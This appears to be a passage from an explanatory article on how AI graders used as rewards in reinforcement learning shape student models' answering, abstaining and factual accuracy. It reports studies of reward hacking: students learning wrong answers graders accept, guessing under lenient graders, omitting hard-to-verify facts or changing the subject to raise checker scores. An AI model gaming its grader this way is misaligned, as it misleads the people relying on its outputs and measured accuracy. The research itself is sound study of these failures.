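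Abstentions can also distort the error rates that companies report. Suppose a chatbot makes 900 claims about familiar subjects, of which 3% are false, and 100 about unfamiliar ones, of which 20% are false. Its true error rate is 4.7%. A grader that judges the familiar claims perfectly and abstains on the rest will report an error rate of 3%. If the company publishes that figure without saying what share of each kind of claim the grader judged, readers can't tell that the grader skipped the claims most likely to be false.

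## What models learn when such a grader trains them

When a grader's verdicts train another model, a wrong verdict can change how that model answers questions the grader never graded. Yue and Vance ran 814 training runs to find out which errors spread this way. Errors about single answers mostly stayed with the questions where the grader made them, but doubt about a whole kind of question spread widely, and models stopped giving correct answers they were still able to give.

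### From verdict to reward

In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model in training (the student) answers the same question several times. The grader judges each answer, and its verdict sets the reward. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

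Yue and Vance gave a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Suppose a student gives eight answers about the capital of the Roman Republic, seven saying "Rome" and one saying "I don't know". If the grader accepts "Rome", each "Rome" has an advantage of about +0.4 and "I don't know" has −2.6. If the grader rejects "Rome", the signs reverse, and training pushes the student towards "I don't know" on a question it was answering correctly. If the grader accepts an invented capital, that answer earns the same reward as a real one, and training pushes the student towards inventing answers instead of saying "I don't know".

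A reward for "I don't know" is needed because otherwise guessing costs nothing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two schemes on questions with known answers. When "I don't know" scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B stopped saying it and got 63.3% of questions wrong, averaged over four benchmarks. When it scored 0, halfway between right (+1) and wrong (−1), the model got only 20.5% wrong, while its correct answers fell from 36.7% to 31.0%. (GRPO treats this second scheme and Yue and Vance's as identical, since it only compares rewards within a group.)

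If a student model gets a reward of 0.5 for saying "I don't know", it does better by answering only when the grader is more likely than not to accept the answer. The chance of acceptance depends on the grader's errors as well as the student's knowledge. One of Yue and Vance's graders, Qwen3.5 9B, normally accepted 87% of Llama's right answers and 49% of its wrong ones. If those rates held for every question, a student with only a 3% chance of being right would get a higher expected reward by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

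### Making the grader stricter

To stop students from guessing, Yue and Vance raised each grader's acceptance threshold from the usual 0.5 until the grader accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained student's answers. Telling the Qwen grader to accept only answers it was certain of had made little difference.

A strict grader, one that accepts fewer answers than are right, must reject some right answers however much it knows. Its knowledge and biases only determine which ones. If a share *R* of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share *A* of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − *A*/*R* of the right ones. On PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a grader that accepts 35% of all answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones.

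The students were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each run, a student trained on 750 short factual questions from one of three datasets, and the researchers then tested it on about 750 others. They used five graders of roughly the students' size, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a grader with reference answers, and a plain answer key. They also built artificial graders whose errors they could control.

### What false acceptances teach

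A model can learn in training to give wrong answers that its grader accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters grade its own answers to school maths problems, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of graders from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. When Zhou instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose slightly and the grader's acceptance rate didn't become inflated.

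Zhou had kept accuracy on the maths test low by limiting the model's reasoning. The problem didn't appear on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model already got right 89% of the time. Zhou didn't test rare facts, but they probably resemble the maths test more closely, since models get most of them wrong.

More capable graders may be harder to fool. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested 12 pairings of graders and students. Graders that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less after training. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14.

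In Zhou's study, making the grader write down its own answer before grading cut false acceptances from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works for school maths because the grader can solve most of the problems. For rare entities, the grader's own answer would often be wrong, so this method could replace false acceptances with false rejections.

Yue and Vance's student models also learned the wrong answers that their graders rewarded, but this mostly did not extend to new questions. A grader accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other graders did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. After training, an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers accepted 83–85% of its student's wrong answers on training questions, but only 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

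Little of the grader's correct knowledge passed to the students either. The researchers compared trained students with an untrained student that answered each question 32 times and said "I don't know" where its answers agreed least. At the same rate of "I don't know", students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained student on a 100-point scale, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. The grader's knowledge added about one correct answer per hundred new questions. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only reinforce answers the student already gives, and that the student doesn't have the grader's help on new questions.

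The student's readiness to answer carries over to new questions. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions after training with the lenient Qwen grader, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. So training with the lenient grader led Llama to keep guessing, but Llama learned few specific falsehoods that it repeated elsewhere.

### Eleven rejections and a lost category

False rejections did more damage when they were concentrated on one kind of question. Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, and the strict Qwen grader rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

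The researchers then tested Llama on the capitals they had used to compare graders, none of which were in the training questions. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the 270 former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former states whose capitals it had named correctly, but for 1% of the present-day ones. For example, it no longer named the capitals of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia or South Vietnam, but it still answered Astana for Kazakhstan.

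To show that the rejections caused this, Yue and Vance replaced the grader with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict grader, Mistral-Nemo. They changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states. The table shows the share of known capitals that each student then refused to give for former states outside the training set, averaged over two runs.

| Correct training answers rejected | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
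|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The 31% is uncertain because the two runs gave 9% and 54%. A second test used verdicts from a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. In that test, Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when all 12 answers on the list were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

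The students' refusals also depended more strictly on topic than the grader's rejections did. A strict OLMo grader would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day countries. The Llama students it trained refused 89% of the questions in the first group but only 5% of those in the second.

The students could still name the capitals. After training with the strict Qwen grader, Llama refused some of the questions, but when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of those cases.

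Combining graders didn't prevent the loss. A majority vote of five graders, made equally strict, still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. After training with this vote, Llama refused 95% of the known capitals and Qwen refused 85%. A less strict vote would have rejected only two to four of the 12, but the researchers didn't train a student with it.

Another option is to leave the grader lenient and raise the reward for "I don't know". Raising it to 0.85 largely avoided the loss of former-state capitals, but Qwen gave about twice as many wrong answers as it did with the answer key and the same reward.

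### Why the usual figures miss it

A developer who monitored only accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" could easily miss the lost category, because strict graders changed which answers the students withheld but hardly changed how many. Students trained with strict graders withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students whose graders rejected right answers at random, at the same overall rate of "I don't know".

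The result is even clearer in the test with the more lenient verdicts. Llama said "I don't know" to 8% of new PopQA questions when the list accepted the 12 answers, and to 6% when it rejected them. The students trained with the rejections had lost nearly all the former states' capitals, yet they seemed slightly more likely to answer.

Yue and Vance suggest checking before training which kinds of question the grader rejects, using answers that the untrained model gives consistently. After training, they suggest counting refusals separately for each kind. This works only if someone thinks to separate the affected category. Counting this way revealed a second affected category, questions asking which country a place is in, but it missed the questions about former states because they were counted with the other capital questions, whose answers the graders mostly accepted.

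### Is this about ignorance, and does it apply to recent events?

Llama stopped giving capitals it had known mainly because the grader was strict, as when it rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic. When the researchers made the Qwen grader accept only 35% of answers, Llama refused to give about 73% of the former states' capitals it had known, even though the grader had the reference answers. When the grader had the references and its normal threshold, Llama refused none of them.

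Missing knowledge still contributes to false rejections. On TriviaQA, the strict Qwen grader could answer 67–81% of the questions where it rejected a right answer, compared with 93–96% of those where it accepted one. It was therefore more likely to reject a right answer when it couldn't answer the question itself, although these cases made up a minority of its false rejections.

The evidence on rare entities is limited because the PopQA training questions were about the dataset's best-known subjects. An earlier test asked for the capitals of present-day places, most of them little known. After training with the strict Qwen grader, Llama refused to give 80% of the capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 61%. When answers were rejected at random instead, the figures were 63% and 17%, so strictness alone could account for most of Llama's loss.

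Yue and Vance didn't test post-cutoff claims. Doubt about recent events could plausibly spread in the same way, because a year or a new name in a question could mark the category as clearly as "Yugoslavia" does. Citation checkers that reject nearly all genuine papers from the latest year may already have this bias. A student can lose only answers it would otherwise give, so the risk is greatest when an older grader trains a model that has newer data or can search the web.

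Pęzik and colleagues found that models' refusal rates on questions about events after their knowledge drops ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They link the variation to differences in the later stages of training, but didn't test whether graders' false rejections contributed. Refusing is also often the right response when a model doesn't know the answer.

There are other reasons for caution. Yue and Vance's main students were small by current standards and answered only short questions, and each combination of student and grader had only two to six runs. The researchers also limited how far training could move a student from its original behaviour. They also tried open-ended requests, but the graders' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so the experiment couldn't test whether the effect occurs there.

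### Rewards based on a web search

A grader that searches during training can reward true claims that it couldn't have checked from memory. The developer still has to decide how to score a claim when the search finds no evidence for or against it.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded only claims that web pages supported. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims have support, the main part of the reward is *F*/(*T* + 1). An answer with five claims, all supported, gets 5/6, or 0.83. Adding a true claim about an obscure person that no page confirms lowers this to 5/7, or 0.71. This gives the model being trained an incentive to leave out the facts that are hardest to look up.

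A model trained by such a grader can also change the subject. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. The researchers added a reward for answers that a grader preferred to the original model's. With this added reward, the average share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1% on six benchmarks. They used the same kind of checker for training and testing, though it ran on different models, and no people checked the results.

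Such checkers wrongly reject many claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that a similar checker had judged. Where the two people agreed, the checker was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Checking the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results cut the share of claims rated as supported by about 20 percentage points.

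Amatya and colleagues also reran five factuality training methods on one model and found no substantial improvement from any of them. They ran Chen and Kulikov's method for only a tenth of the published number of steps, so their result doesn't show that that method's original gains were false.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) treats missing evidence the opposite way. An answer earns 0 if the retrieved documents contradict it and 1 otherwise. A true claim that none of the documents mention therefore passes, and so does "I don't know". The table compares this reward with two others for Qwen3 8B.

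| Reward used in training | Wrong answers on PopQA | Unsupported claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Grader's score for overall quality, no search | 68.8% | 80.4% |
| Share of claims that documents support | 43.6% | 51.7% |
| 1 unless documents contradict the answer | 26.8% | 45.8% |

Training with the grader without search barely improved accuracy on PopQA and made the biographies worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because that grader scored general quality while the other two rewards were based only on facts.

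The model trained with the contradiction reward made fewer errors mainly because it said less. It answered "I don't know" to 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 but kept nearly all the correct ones. When it had to answer every PopQA question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Like Yue and Vance's students, it had learned when to answer but had learned hardly any new facts.

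The weakness of this reward is that a model can earn it with made-up claims, as long as no document contradicts them. The researchers dropped training questions for which they found fewer than three documents, so their results are little evidence about subjects with almost no coverage, where made-up claims would most often go uncontradicted. They also downloaded the documents before training began, so the grader couldn't catch false claims about events after the download.

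A third approach is to give unreliable verdicts less weight. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim twice, the second time without the most relevant sentences of the evidence. If the score barely changes, the verdict probably didn't depend on that evidence, and it counts for less in training. In a pilot with three checkers, verdicts that depended more on the evidence were more often right. The method could reduce the weight of false rejections of rare facts, because when the evidence doesn't cover the claim, removing sentences from it should barely change the score. Xie and colleagues didn't test that case, and the method can't be used when the grader has no evidence.

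### Training without a grader

If a grader's knowledge adds so little, a student may not need a grader to learn when to answer. Yue and Vance had the untrained student answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they used that answer as the key. If fewer agreed, they rewarded only "I don't know."

Averaged over both students and all three datasets, this training scored 0.2 points below training with the real answer key, a difference that could easily be chance. It also preserved most of what the students knew about the capitals of former states. Llama refused to answer questions about 11% of the capitals it had known and Qwen 9%, compared with 98% and 82% after training with the strict Qwen grader.

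The method fails when a student is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when about 29 of the 32 agreed. A threshold of 20 rewarded too many errors, and Qwen scored 3.4 points lower than when it was trained with the answer key. Finding a suitable threshold requires a sample of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some human labels.

Better-informed graders still gave somewhat better results. Students trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average than students trained on their own answers, and students trained with a grader that had reference answers scored 3.1 points higher. Neither grader made the students refuse the capitals at its normal threshold.

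*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a related idea to long answers. It bases the reward on facts that the original model already expresses and that the researchers have verified, so training needs no web search.

Rewarding a student model for giving consistent answers can't teach it new facts. If it has no information about a rare entity, its answers will usually differ from one another, and training will teach it to answer "I don't know". Recent events are harder, because all 32 answers may name the same former office-holder, and training would then reward the outdated answer.
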